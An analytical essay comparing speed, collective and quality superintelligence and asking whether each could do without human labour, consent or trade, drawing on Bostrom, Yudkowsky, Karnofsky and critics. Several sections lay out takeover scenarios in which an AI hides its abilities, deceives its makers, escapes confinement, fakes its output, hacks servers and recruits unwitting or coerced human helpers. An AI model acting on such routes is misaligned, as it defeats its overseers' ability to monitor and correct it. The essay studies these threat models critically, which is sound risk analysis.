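# Speed, collective and quality superintelligence, and whether each could act without humans

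## Three forms of superintelligence and three ways of depending on people

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many very general kinds of thinking. Chess programs and calculators don't count, because each beats people in only one narrow field. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described three forms: a mind much faster than a human one, a great many minds working together, and a mind that is qualitatively smarter than a human one.

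All three terms describe thinking. Thinking machines also need electricity, chips, cooling and repairs, which people provide for now. Whether a superintelligence could ever do without people is disputed, and the answer may differ by form.

### The three forms

A speed superintelligence can do all that a human intellect can do, but orders of magnitude faster. Bostrom's simplest example is a whole brain emulation, meaning a software copy of a human brain that runs on a computer. At 10,000 times human speed it would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed it would get through a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The arithmetic is fine: four hours at the lower speed come to about four and a half years of unbroken thought, and a thousand years divided by a million is a little under nine hours. (Whether a human-like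 mind could stand it is another matter. Bostrom concedes in a note that an emulation might go mad or fall into a rut, and that with a fixed stock of neurons it would at some point have to forget one thing for each new thing it learned. An AI of a different design might avoid both problems.)

Thinking faster doesn't speed up physical events, so the outside world would seem almost still to such a mind. Bostrom imagines someone dropping a teacup in front of a mind that runs at 10,000 times human speed, and says the cup would seem to take several hours to reach the carpet. His figure is a little high, since a cup falls one metre in under half a second, which would feel like about an hour and a quarter. That is still a long wait, and slower processes would seem to take far longer. A parcel that comes the next day would arrive after 27 subjective years.

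For this reason Bostrom expects a fast mind to prefer digital work, where things happen at its own pace. If it must handle matter, he expects it to use very small actuators (devices through which a computer acts on matter, such as robot arms or valves). Small things can move back and forth more quickly than large ones because a system's natural frequency tends to be inversely proportional to its length. Bostrom cites the economist Robin Hanson's idea of robot bodies 7 millimetres tall, about 1/260 of a person's height, that move at 260 times normal speed. By the same proportion, a mind at 10,000 times human speed would want a body less than a fifth of a millimetre tall, and a mind at a million times human speed would want one about the size of a bacterium. Someone who works more slowly would have to build the first of these bodies.

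Distance would also slow communication between very fast minds. Light travels roughly a million times faster than a jet plane, so to a mind sped up a million-fold, a message to the other side of the world would seem to take about as long as the flight does to a human passenger. Bostrom concludes that very fast minds that need to communicate often might all run on computers in one building. This would shorten the delays, but it would also make the minds easier to switch off.

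A collective superintelligence is a system of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many general domains, far exceeds that of any present cognitive system. People have long experience of weaker versions, such as firms, universities and countries. Bostrom sets the threshold far above these, and increasing the world's population by half would not come close to reaching it. He illustrates the idea with MegaEarth, a planet with today's communication technology and a million times today's population. If a Newton or an Einstein comes along once in every ten billion people, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once. Such a system does best at work that its members can split into parts, do at the same time and check separately, such as designing a space shuttle.

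Two of Bostrom's remarks about collectives bear on independence from people. A collective could become so tightly integrated that it turned into a single, smarter mind. A collective superintelligence also needn't be wise. It could run most kinds of business and invent most kinds of technology but still get a few large questions badly wrong. Cutting itself off from its human suppliers too early would be one such mistake.

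A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and its thinking is vastly better in quality, so it can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot. This form is the hardest to picture, so Bostrom approaches it through animals. Elephants and whales probably have brains with more raw computing power than ours, and ants live in large and orderly societies, but none of them has anything like human technology. Some of the human advantage must therefore come from how our brains are built, not just from speed or numbers. He also points to people with congenital amusia, who can't recognise a simple tune but are otherwise normal. If recognising tunes takes special circuitry, there may be other talents, perhaps far more useful, for which no human has the circuitry. A mind with such talents might solve problems whose parts depend on one another so closely that nobody can verify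 one step without the rest. Bostrom doubts that any number of ordinary people could solve some of these problems, just as an office full of mediocre writers might never produce a novel as good as Proust's.

### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom compares the three forms by their direct and indirect reach. Direct reach covers the tasks a superintelligence can do with the abilities it already has. Indirect reach covers what it could do eventually, by first building the tools or other forms of superintelligence it lacks.

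Bostrom holds that the three forms differ in direct reach, but he gives no fixed ranking, since much depends on how fast the fast mind is and how large the collective is. Other things being equal, speed helps most with long chains of sequential steps, and numbers help most with tasks that can be divided. Quality superintelligence is "in some vague sense" the most capable, because it could solve problems that the other two could not solve in practice. Bostrom considers all three equal in indirect reach. A fast mind could spend subjective centuries designing a smarter one, a smarter mind could design faster hardware, and either could make copies.

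This second claim is weaker than it sounds. Bostrom gives present-day humanity the same indirect reach as a superintelligence, on the supposition that people will eventually build some form of one. Equal indirect reach is therefore compatible with a very long wait, although he adds that any of the three forms could produce the others sooner than people could produce the first.

Elsewhere in the same chapter, Bostrom applies a stricter standard, which is what a system can achieve with finite memory and in reasonable time. He notes that an average person with unlimited paper and time could in principle do by hand any computation a machine can do, but nobody concludes from this that the average person could have come up with general relativity. By the stricter standard, the length of the indirect path matters a great deal, and some of it may consist of waiting for experiments and building work,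 which thinking can speed up only so much.

Later in the book, Bostrom attaches two conditions to indirect reach: the system faces no significant intelligent opposition, and it has some actuator good enough to start building with. He thinks that in a world with a working human civilisation, an ordinary screen would meet the second condition, because a human accomplice, the easiest first actuator to obtain, could read instructions from it.

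In a note on how quickly an AI might improve, Bostrom points out that even a completely isolated project starts with computers, scientific concepts and trained staff, which come from the whole world economy and many centuries of development. So the equality of indirect reach holds among systems that already have much of what people made. It doesn't establish how much more human help each form would need, or for how long.

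### Whether "collective" is a form of its own

In *Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Katja Grace (2014) asked what it could mean for intelligence to be better. A baker can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. Speed and quality seemed to her to be ways to be more intelligent in this sense. She was less sure about "collective", which seemed more like a means of becoming faster or doing better work than a separate way of being smarter.

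In her view, a collective can use its numbers only on a task that divides into parts, generally has more communication overhead between the parts, and has no member that works as quickly as a single fast mind. She infers that a comparably fast single mind can do anything a collective can, at least as well. For example, a person working at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people at normal speed find it only a little sooner than one would. She allows an exception for diversity, since a group brings different knowledge and approaches, but gives it little weight because one fast system could also try different approaches at different times.

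The argument seems right for thinking, although a single mind may find it harder than a group to notice its own blind spots. It holds only partly for physical work. A mind at 10,000 times human speed could steer thousands of ordinary robot arms, as a large staff could, by attending to each in turn. It would still need the arms, though, and its speed gives it no advantage over a collective in that respect. Copies spread over many sites are also harder to find and stop than one mind in one place, an advantage that Grace's comparison leaves out.

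Commenters on Grace's post also questioned whether a larger population would bring the gains suggested by MegaEarth. One pointed out that Europe had fewer than 200 million people in 1700 and still had Newton, and claimed, from an unpublished count, that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. The commenter blamed organisation, arguing that more scientists can be hired but the scientific community can't read or recognise proportionally more work. Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. One of them, who had worked on graphene, described experiments that became much harder within a few years. None of this is strong evidence, and the participants admitted that the same facts fit both explanations. The difference matters for machines because better-organised copies could avoid the organisational problem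 but would still find the remaining discoveries harder.

### Real systems mix the forms

A system could in principle have one form of superintelligence without another. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, discuss limiting a machine's hardware as a safety measure, and warn that a system held to human speed could still be superintelligent in quality. In practice the forms are harder to separate. Bostrom remarks that speed and quality are hard to tell apart in any AI whose design doesn't follow the brain, presumably because extra computing steps can produce either a quicker answer or a better one. Speed and numbers can also substitute for each other, so an employer who saw only the output could not tell whether it came from a few very fast minds or many slow ones. *How much is 1.8 million years of work*, a post on the Effective Altruism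 Forum, calculates that matching an AI system that did that much work in 2.4 months would take around 40 million people working ordinary hours.

A recent industry definition does not separate the three forms. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks that interest people. To illustrate the scale, the paper describes tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably outperform that group and would need perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The paper adds that one ASI may consist of millions of instances running in parallel.

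Genewein and colleagues include the date in that definition so that the human experts can't first build an ASI and then let it solve the problem. With unlimited time and technology, every group of people could do this and pass the test. In Bostrom's terms, the definition is based on superintelligence's direct reach.

They also list six advantages of digital minds over biological ones, all of which grow with more computing power. They don't sort these advantages by Bostrom's forms, so the right-hand column below adds a rough sorting.

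| Advantage | What it allows | Form it mainly strengthens |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Taking in several books within seconds | Speed |
| Internal processing speed | Reasoning faster, or along more lines at once | Speed, partly collective |
| Working memory and memorisation | Holding and recalling far more than a person can | Quality |
| Substrate independence | Moving to another computer, perhaps while running | None in particular |
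| Lossless replication | Copying a mind with its skills and memories intact | Collective |
| High-bandwidth sharing of experience | Passing on to every copy what one copy has learned | Collective |

A system that had all six would be fast, numerous and perhaps qualitatively smarter. Substrate independence doesn't strengthen any one form of superintelligence, but a mind that can move between computers is harder to shut down. The list doesn't include any physical means of acting. Genewein and colleagues mention sensors and actuators as things an AI may or may not have, and they exclude forecasts about robotics from their scope. They also insist that an ASI would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. So a system could fully meet their definition and still be unable to do a simple physical task such as changing a fuse.

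### Labour, consent and trade

A system can depend on people in several ways, and it can shed one dependence while it keeps the others.

A superintelligence depends on labour if it would stop or be unable to grow without people's physical or mental work. A lift depends on labour in this sense because, once its cable wears out, it can't run until a mechanic replaces it.

A superintelligence depends on consent if it needs people to agree to help, or needs those who could stop it to let it continue. A street market, for example, needs a permit from the town council, which does none of the market's work but can close it.

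A superintelligence depends on trade if it needs goods and services that it can get only by trading with people, or that cost it less to trade for than to make or take. A dentist who bakes well could do without the baker, but she may still buy her bread because an hour at the surgery pays for more loaves than she could bake in that hour.

These ways of depending on people often go together, as when a firm hires a willing electrician for a wage, but they can also occur separately. A press gang gets labour from sailors without their consent. A courier who carries a sealed parcel has agreed to carry it but may not know what it is for, so "consent" is ambiguous when the helper doesn't know the plan. An official who controls the power switch may do no work for the system and still decide whether it runs.

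The same distinctions apply to the ways Bostrom thinks an AI could get physical results. It could hack into robots and automated laboratories, persuade people to do physical work for it, or earn money online and buy services. Hacking requires nobody's consent, but the AI would still depend on machines that people built and maintain. Persuasion relies on people's labour and a form of consent, though possibly one obtained under false pretences. Buying services is trade, and the seller needn't know who the customer is.

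### Three meanings of "without humans"

People who argue about whether AI could act without humans often have different situations in mind.

One of the three ways of depending on people concerns whether the machines would keep going if everybody vanished. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposes "self-sufficient AI" as a milestone, meaning an AI population that could survive and grow indefinitely with no humans left. This tests only whether AI depends on human labour, not on consent or trade, because nobody remains to refuse or to sell.

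In another case, people are present and resist. They can cut the power, destroy the data centres or refuse to supply parts, so the system must above all be able to act without their consent. It may still have plenty of human labour. Conquerors have usually had local collaborators, and a superintelligence that beat its opponents with human help would have acted against humans without being self-sufficient.

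The system may also act before people notice. The human economy keeps running, so the system can rely on it for power and deliveries, and people don't object because they don't know what is happening. This requires the least machinery of the system's own, but the plan must stay secret until it is complete. A fast mind gains less than one might expect if the plan includes a physical step that takes a month, because investigators get the same month.

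Bostrom's takeover scenario passes through all of these. In a covert phase, the AI hides its abilities and prepares. Once it is strong enough not to need secrecy, it acts openly, perhaps by first eliminating anyone who could oppose it, and then builds its own physical infrastructure. Success at one stage doesn't guarantee success at the next. A system that won by a surprise attack before it could run a power station would shut down when the electricity failed.

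Serious thinkers defend four views on whether a superintelligence would keep depending on people. The first is that better thinking alone would be enough to end the dependence, because a sufficiently smart mind would find a way to quickly turn a little human help into machinery of its own. The second is that minds of roughly human quality could manage this too, if they ran fast enough and in large enough numbers. The third, against both, is that none of the three forms could speed up experiments, construction and supply chains very much. The fourth is that a superintelligence would go on trading with people even if it could manage alone, because trade would take fewer resources than making everything itself or taking it by force.

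## The view that better thinking alone would be enough

People who hold this view think that a mind far enough above ours would need human help only briefly, because it would soon invent machinery to replace its helpers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts it most bluntly. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence will kill everyone, he claims that a smart enough system with a reasonable channel to the outside world won't find it hard to "bootstrap to overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure". He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Bostrom had given a more cautious version in chapters 5 and 6 of *Superintelligence*.

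Put together, their argument about independence runs roughly as follows:

1. Humans dominate other animals because of how they think, not because of their strength.
2. A mind could stand above humans by a similar gap.
3. Such a mind would find technologies that humans don't foresee.
4. Some of those technologies would give it its own means of production.
5. It would then need nobody.

Many animals are stronger than people, and Bostrom attributes human dominance to a slightly larger set of mental faculties. If such a small difference mattered that much, a larger one might matter more. Yudkowsky cites AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself without studying human games. Within about a day, it had surpassed everything people had worked out about Go. This does show that human ability isn't a ceiling, but Go, unlike engineering, has fixed rules and practice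 games that use almost no resources.

Hardly anyone disputes that there are inventions nobody has thought of yet. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a scientist in 1850 would have struggled to guess the inventions of the next hundred years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which covers a wider range of worries, also lists technologies that nobody has yet concretely anticipated among its risks.

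The final step looks almost trivial once the AI has its own means of production. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people would only slow a superintelligence down, just as a chess program now does worse with a human teammate than alone. Yudkowsky rejects the hope that people could sell it something, arguing in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that they would also have to be the cheapest supplier. But the chess comparison covers only thinking. An AI with no robots needs a mechanic to repair its cooling system, so he doesn't slow it down.

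### Machinery that copies itself

The view therefore depends mostly on the claim that unforeseen technology would include a complete means of production. Yudkowsky and Soares's main candidate is very small machinery that copies itself. They argue that such machinery is possible because it already exists. Single-celled algae are in effect solar-powered factories that can double their numbers in less than a day.

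Yudkowsky and Soares also think that engineers could do much better than algae, because evolution is a poor designer. Natural selection keeps only changes that help straight away, so it can't reach a design that needs several changes at once. A nerve in the giraffe runs from the brain down the neck, round an artery near the heart and back up to the throat, fifteen feet in all, because the layout made sense in fish and later changes only stretched it. Human designers can make several changes at once, and their aircraft carry loads ten thousand times as heavy as any bird can. For small machines, Yudkowsky and Soares rely on *Nanosystems*, a 1992 book in which the engineer Eric Drexler calculated what factories built atom by atom could do. They conclude from it that such factories could double in number every hour.

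The doubling time matters far more than the size of the first machine. One gram of machinery that doubled every day would weigh over a million tonnes after 40 days, if it had the room, energy and materials. Equipment that took a year to double would need 40 years to grow as much. An AI would need people for only one small job at the start if its machinery doubled daily, but for decades if it doubled yearly.

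GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* found little consensus about whether such machinery is feasible or how to develop it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the first superhuman AIs may not be able to do everything physics permits. But their "best guess" is that a superintelligence could work out how to build the machinery, mainly because they think the task mostly requires thinking.

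They add that their book doesn't depend on this guess, since people would lose to a superintelligence even in a world without any such technology. The book's takeover story doesn't use it, and Astral Codex Ten's review notes that they offer the story only as an example. This is a fair defence of the book, whose opening premise, according to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, is that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to. Whether it could then do without people is a further question, and the answer depends on the guess about machinery. This distinction is easy to miss in Bostrom's book too. A university's argument map of it, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, has a single premise that gives the AI "the cognitive and physical means" to control everything on Earth, as if having one kind of means meant having the other.

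### Six superpowers

Bostrom names six "superpowers", the abilities that would matter most to an AI that wanted control of the world. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 8*, a later post in the reading group that Grace wrote for, an ability counts only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI with all six would take control almost by definition, so the question is whether better thinking would produce them. Bostrom doesn't work out what each would still require from people, so the right-hand column is an inference.

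| Superpower | What the AI could do with it | What it would still take from people |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improve its own design | Computers and electricity |
| Strategising | Reach distant goals against opposition | Little |
| Social manipulation | Win support, escape control | Their labour and agreement |
| Hacking | Steal money and computing power, take over machines | Machines that people built and maintain |
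| Technology research | Develop weapons, surveillance and space transport | Laboratories and materials, until it has its own |
| Economic productivity | Earn money | Customers and suppliers |

An AI could use social manipulation, hacking and economic productivity to get people's resources, but only technology research could end its need for people. Without people, social manipulation and economic productivity would be useless, and hacking would soon become useless too because nobody would maintain the machines.

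Bostrom doesn't require an AI to start with all six superpowers. He holds that a system able to learn and to raise its own intelligence can indirectly gain every other intellectual ability, so an AI that began as a gifted programmer could teach itself to be persuasive. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes this. It separates three meanings that "intelligence" seems to have in Bostrom's book: the ability to do nearly all the mental tasks humans do, a single measurable quantity like IQ, and skill at prediction and planning. Runaway self-improvement is plausible for a single quantity, which can feed its own growth. But all six superpowers are likely only for a system that already has the full range of human abilities, and there may be no single quantity that raises them all. An AI could therefore plan brilliantly and still be very bad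 at winning a stranger's trust.

One reader replied that an AI could improve several abilities at once, which seems right, though it would presumably take longer. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence already covers a very broad range of thinking. So the objection weakens his account of how quickly a system would become superintelligent more than his account of what it could do afterwards.

### From human hands to none

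Bostrom's takeover scenario has four phases, and the AI uses people differently in each.

In the first phase, called pre-criticality, researchers build a "seed AI", an early system that can improve its own design. People supply everything at this point. They write the software, run the computers, pay for both and approve the project, while the AI gradually becomes more useful to them.

The recursive self-improvement phase begins when the AI does most of the work of improving itself. It no longer needs its programmers' ideas, but it still depends on the people who own its data centre and pay for its electricity. It keeps improving only as long as they allow it or fail to notice.

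In the next stage, covert preparation, the AI makes a long-term plan, behaves well in front of its makers and, if they have confined it, escapes. It needs people in more ways during this stage than at any later point. It needs workers for physical tasks, money (earned or stolen) to pay them, and officials who don't object. None of these people has to understand what they are helping with.

Yudkowsky's usual example belongs to this phase. The AI orders components online from ordinary suppliers, then pays or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is involved to put them together. The result is a crude first factory, which builds the real machinery, and from then on the AI does its own building. The helper's work might take an afternoon, but the plan also depends on the suppliers' staff, the delivery drivers and everyone who keeps the power on, so the AI relies on a whole economy for a short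 time.

*AGI Ruin* also describes other routes to the same point, all of which rely on people. The developers might authorise the AI to build the machinery. The AI might take over enough computers, which people maintain, to create a smarter successor. Or it might be so good at influencing people that any two-way contact with them would be enough, though that depends on how far persuasion can go.

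In the last phase, overt implementation, the AI acts openly and no longer needs permission or money. Whether it still needs labour depends on what it built while hiding. Yudkowsky writes that losing to such a mind would look at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling dead within the same second. AI Impacts, a research group, objects that in anything like today's society this would probably doom the AI too, because people run the power stations and make the replacement parts it needs.

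The objection doesn't rule out Yudkowsky's own example, in which the self-copying machinery comes before the attack. But an AI that means to outlive its helpers has to be able to replace them before its stocks run out, so it must secretly build industry as well as make plans. Microscopic machinery might stay hidden while it multiplied, but new power stations and chip factories would be much harder to hide.

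### What made humans dominant

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who reviewed Bostrom's book, doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. He argued that brains grew far more before humans appeared than in the final step to humans, yet the earlier growth brought no comparable gain. Bostrom compares a superintelligence's relation to us with our relation to a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if it were more like an elephant's relation to a mouse, since an elephant has a much larger brain but has little effect on how mice live.

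Another doubt is whether individual intelligence explains human dominance. Stewart-Williams, in *How Culture Makes Us Smarter*, observes that ten thousand years ago the height of chimpanzee culture was fishing for termites with twigs, and that it still is. Over the same period humans went from stone tools to spacecraft. Human brains changed little in that time, so better brains can't explain the progress. People learned from their predecessors and added a bit. Tests comparing young children with chimpanzees and monkeys, reported in Scientific American's *Sharing the Wealth (of Knowledge)*, suggest that collaboration in learning may be the key to this accumulation of knowledge.

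Levy, in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, concludes that AIs which rely on processing power alone, without culture to build on, are unlikely to outcompete us. Bostrom also gives culture a role. He thinks that greater intelligence let humans pass on culture more efficiently, so that knowledge accumulated. But a participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 8* asked why general intelligence should get the credit, when humans might have improved only at storing and communicating information. If so, machines would stand to gain from sharing knowledge better, which is an advantage of having many copies more than of the quality of one mind.

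Others in that discussion argued over how able humans were before much culture had accumulated. One claimed that people 20,000 years ago were closer in capability to chimpanzees than to people with modern technology. Another answered that Palaeolithic humans, unlike chimpanzees, had already spread across the planet. But they relied on fire, clothing and stone tools, which are also culture, so their spread is weak evidence of what humans could do without it. The likeliest account seems to be that some difference in how humans think allowed culture to accumulate, and that this accumulation then produced most of the growth in human capability. If so, the comparison with animals is good evidence that a new kind of mind can become dominant, but poor evidence that one such mind could do so alone or soon.

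Yudkowsky and Soares answer the part about time by saying that an AI doesn't have to repeat human history, because it can read the results. Today's language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so Levy's argument about minds without culture hardly applies to them. AlphaZero also shows that a machine can sometimes build up its own record where no human one exists. The reply works well for knowledge that people wrote down or that a computer can simulate, but it leaves out tacit knowledge, the skill that people never fully wrote down, such as how to keep a particular factory machine working.

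Human dominance is also an odd model for independence. Humans dominated horses for thousands of years and relied on them throughout for transport and ploughing, even though the horses didn't understand what the work was for. People stopped needing horses only after building engines, which took a long accumulation of metalworking, mining and science. By this analogy, a superintelligence might rule people long before it could manage without them.

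### Technologies that nobody foresees

We can't conclude that an AI could never get its own factories just because no one can think of how it would, since it might use technology that nobody foresees. But that possibility doesn't show that the AI could get them. People in 1850 couldn't foresee the next century's inventions, yet this gave them no reason to expect an engine that runs forever without fuel. There will also be obstacles that nobody foresees.

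*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, is one of the critiques of the book listed in 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* The charge of unfalsifiability would be fair if Yudkowsky and Soares had said only that a smarter mind will think of something, but they also use physics and living things to work out the least that must be possible. They follow the example of the physicist Richard Feynman, who in 1959 allowed 100 atoms for each bit of information and calculated that every book ever written would fit in a cube 1/200 of an inch wide, the size of a speck of dust. He knew the estimate was safe because living cells store information more densely than that. Today the storage element in a memory card is about 0.6 millimetres per side and holds 1/57 of the information Feynman had in mind.

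Yudkowsky and Soares count this as a success for his method, and it was a remarkable forecast. It also shows how long it can take to build something after it has been shown to be possible. Chip makers have had more than sixty years and still haven't reached Feynman's figure. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to close such gaps much faster, but they concede in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* that minds thinking a thousand times faster wouldn't necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster.

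They also point out that engineers need only one design that works. Many designs for flying machines failed, but people still managed to build aeroplanes. This is persuasive for a single invention, but an AI would need more than one to operate without humans. It could choose among many routes, but each would have to supply energy, materials, chips and repairs, including repairs to the repair machines, and if any of these were missing, the rest would stop. Self-copying machinery is so important to the argument because it would provide most of this in one invention. Without it, the AI would have to replace the human economy piece by piece.

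Epoch AI, a research institute, has proposed a more testable way to argue about future technology. Researchers would pick one technology and define it concretely. They would then state their assumptions about the AI, such as the number and speed of AI workers and the actuators they have, and estimate how long those workers would need to achieve it. Epoch's example is a space probe that lands in another star system and builds copies of itself from local materials. A similar estimate for a factory on Earth that copies itself would help researchers judge how long an AI would need people.

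### Better thinking or a head start

Bostrom calls an unbeatable lead a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that no power or group of powers on Earth could stop the leader from doing as it pleased. He thinks a project is most likely to get one if its AI goes from human level to far above it very quickly. *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, gives his model in one line:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

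Optimisation power is the effort put into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Beyond a point Bostrom calls crossover, the system supplies most of that effort itself, so each improvement speeds up the next.

Steep growth can turn a small head start into a huge lead. Suppose two projects follow the same path, six months apart. The leader is about 1.4 times as able as the follower if ability doubles every year, and about 67 million times as able if it doubles every week. If intelligence has no single scale, it's unclear what such a ratio would mean for it, but the calculation works for things one can count, such as self-copying machines. The follower's AI will be just as good six months later, so the lead in this example doesn't require a special kind of mind.

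The economist Robin Hanson, who began debating this online with Yudkowsky in 2008, doubts that one project could quickly match the capacity of the whole world. *Superintelligence 6* uses a simple calculation to show why the feedback from a project's own improvements can be weak. If Google made its search engine 10 per cent faster, its staff would save about 0.05 per cent of their working time, because they spend only a couple of minutes a day searching. Most of what a project needs comes from outside it, and its rivals can buy the same things.

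From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, but it didn't use this head start to take over the world. Bostrom expects an AI to be less restrained than a government by internal disagreement and fear of risk. Even so, the American lead was in weapons, and the country still needed farmers and steelworkers.

Superior thinking isn't strictly necessary in the long run either. Bostrom believes that present human abilities would be enough to settle much of the accessible universe, if they belonged to a single patient and united actor with no opponents. Superior thinking matters most while there are still rivals. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky guesses that five other groups will be able to destroy the world two years after the leading group can. An AI with so short a lead would have to use it to finish something that its rivals could neither copy nor block. Yudkowsky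 and Soares think that self-copying machinery would qualify and that a lead of a few months could be enough. With any slower technology, the AI would probably still be buying parts from human firms when the next AI caught up.

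## The view that speed and numbers would be enough

Some people who take AI takeover seriously expect that AIs that think about as well as humans could eventually manage without us, if they ran fast enough or there were enough of them. On this view, the AIs could learn the human economy's jobs one after another, as any large and hard-working population could, without first inventing microscopic factories.

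### A rival population

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argued that AI systems could defeat humanity through numbers in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He sets aside whether AI systems would want to fight people and asks who would win if they did. He imagines an AI that can do anything a person can do remotely from a computer, but needn't be cleverer than that person. He then works out how many copies its makers could run.

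Developing such a system would take far more computing than running it afterwards, much as writing an operating system costs far more than using one. Karnofsky adapts his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ operations (single steps of arithmetic) and that each copy then uses 10¹⁴ operations per second. Dividing the first number by the second gives the working time that the same amount of computing could pay for:

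10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years

The developer could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky notes that this is more than 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel, and between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. He could have given a higher figure, because the copies could run all 168 hours of the week. They would then work as many hours as nearly 1.3 billion people with 40-hour weeks.

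But the result depends heavily on the two inputs, and later figures for training are much lower. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's algorithms, gives two in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He cites an estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, took 2 × 10²⁵ operations. He also guesses that a future AI with a more brain-like design could reach human level with a thousandth as many operations, and that each copy would run on something like one gaming graphics card. Such a card performs very roughly 10¹⁴ operations per second, which is also Karnofsky's figure for running a copy.

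| Case | Operations to train | Operations per second to run | Copies for one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's assumptions | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | About 317 million |
| The same, with Cotra's central running cost | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ | About 32 million |
| Training on the scale of GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 10¹⁴ | About 6,300 |
| Byrnes's guess | 2 × 10²² | 10¹⁴ | About 6 |

(GPT-4 couldn't do what Karnofsky's AI does. The third row only gives the number of copies if someone managed to train such an AI with as little computing.)

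Karnofsky counts only the copies of an AI that would fit on the computers used to train it, so this method gives six copies instead of hundreds of millions if training takes much less computing power. But every other suitable computer in the world could run copies too. Byrnes includes those computers, and expects that the world will already have enough chips for hundreds of millions of human-level AIs when the first one arrives. His number is therefore similar to Karnofsky's, but Karnofsky's copies would start out on computers that one developer already controls, while Byrnes's AI would have to rent, buy or steal nearly all of its hardware from other people.

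Karnofsky treats a few hundred million copies as a starting point. He thinks there might quickly be billions, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and could research how to run more copies on the same hardware. However, their earnings might not keep up with their numbers. He mentions trading on financial markets as one source of income, but a hundred million excellent traders would all compete for the same mispriced shares.

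To show how AIs without bodies could threaten us, Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge and fast-growing number of highly skilled humans on another planet, who want to bring down our civilisation and can reach it only through the internet. He thinks we should worry about them, and so about the AIs. Unlike people on another planet, the AIs would depend on servers that we could switch off. Karnofsky answers that they would first get a safe site, which he calls an "AI headquarters".

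Karnofsky describes several ways to do it. The AIs might recruit human allies through deception, threats or honest promises of good treatment later, and these allies would rent servers and buy land in their own names. Or the AIs might find security holes in the servers of the company that runs them, and fake their output to seem busy with the company's work. From a safe site they could make money, build factories and robots, and recruit more allies, until governments hesitated to attack them, as they already do with some small countries. He argues that keeping the number of AIs low wouldn't remove the danger, because a single escaped copy could rent computers and multiply.

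One objection is that many companies and governments would have their own AIs, so no single AI could overpower the rest. Karnofsky replies that this balance of power wouldn't help people if the AIs sided with one another, and he assumes from the start that they would. Whether many copies could organise themselves is a separate problem.

If the assumption holds, the argument is good evidence that a large enough population of AIs could stop needing our consent. It is weaker evidence that they could stop needing our labour, because human allies, sellers and landlords help them at nearly every step, and power companies supply them throughout. Karnofsky also counts human enslavement as a defeat, but in that case the AIs would still depend on human work. He expects the headquarters to build factories and robots, but he doesn't estimate how much industry it would need before it could do without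 human suppliers.

### Half a billion years in three days

Karnofsky multiplies the minds. In *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story with a moral, Yudkowsky gives them time instead.

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand could be an Einstein. One night the stars begin to flicker, one star each second. Each star becomes either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer, so people can record the changes as ones and zeros. The flickering stops after a month and a half and about four million digits. The digits form a grid, and the physicists' best guess is that it is a flat image of objects in a five-dimensional space.

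Ten years later a second grid arrives. It fits that guess, with some of the objects slightly moved, so the physicists start working out the laws of motion in the other space. They have to make a large correction after the third grid, but they predict the fifth almost exactly. Over thousands of years, people realize that they are watching tentacled creatures trying to teach them the word for "rock". They infer that their universe is a simulation on the creatures' computer, and that the creatures aren't very bright.

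A million years pass before the creatures explain how to reply. By then most people are in frozen storage, and a crew of nine geniuses at a time looks after the Earth. The humans pretend to be stupid and talk the creatures into giving them internet access. Then they read the creatures' physics papers and spend about a century solving the creatures' equivalent of protein folding. They get laboratories to make the molecules they want and pay one unsuspecting creature to mix vials that arrive in the post. The mixture assembles itself into tiny machines, which build better machines. By this point the creatures have been talking to the humans for three days, which is half a billion years for the humans.

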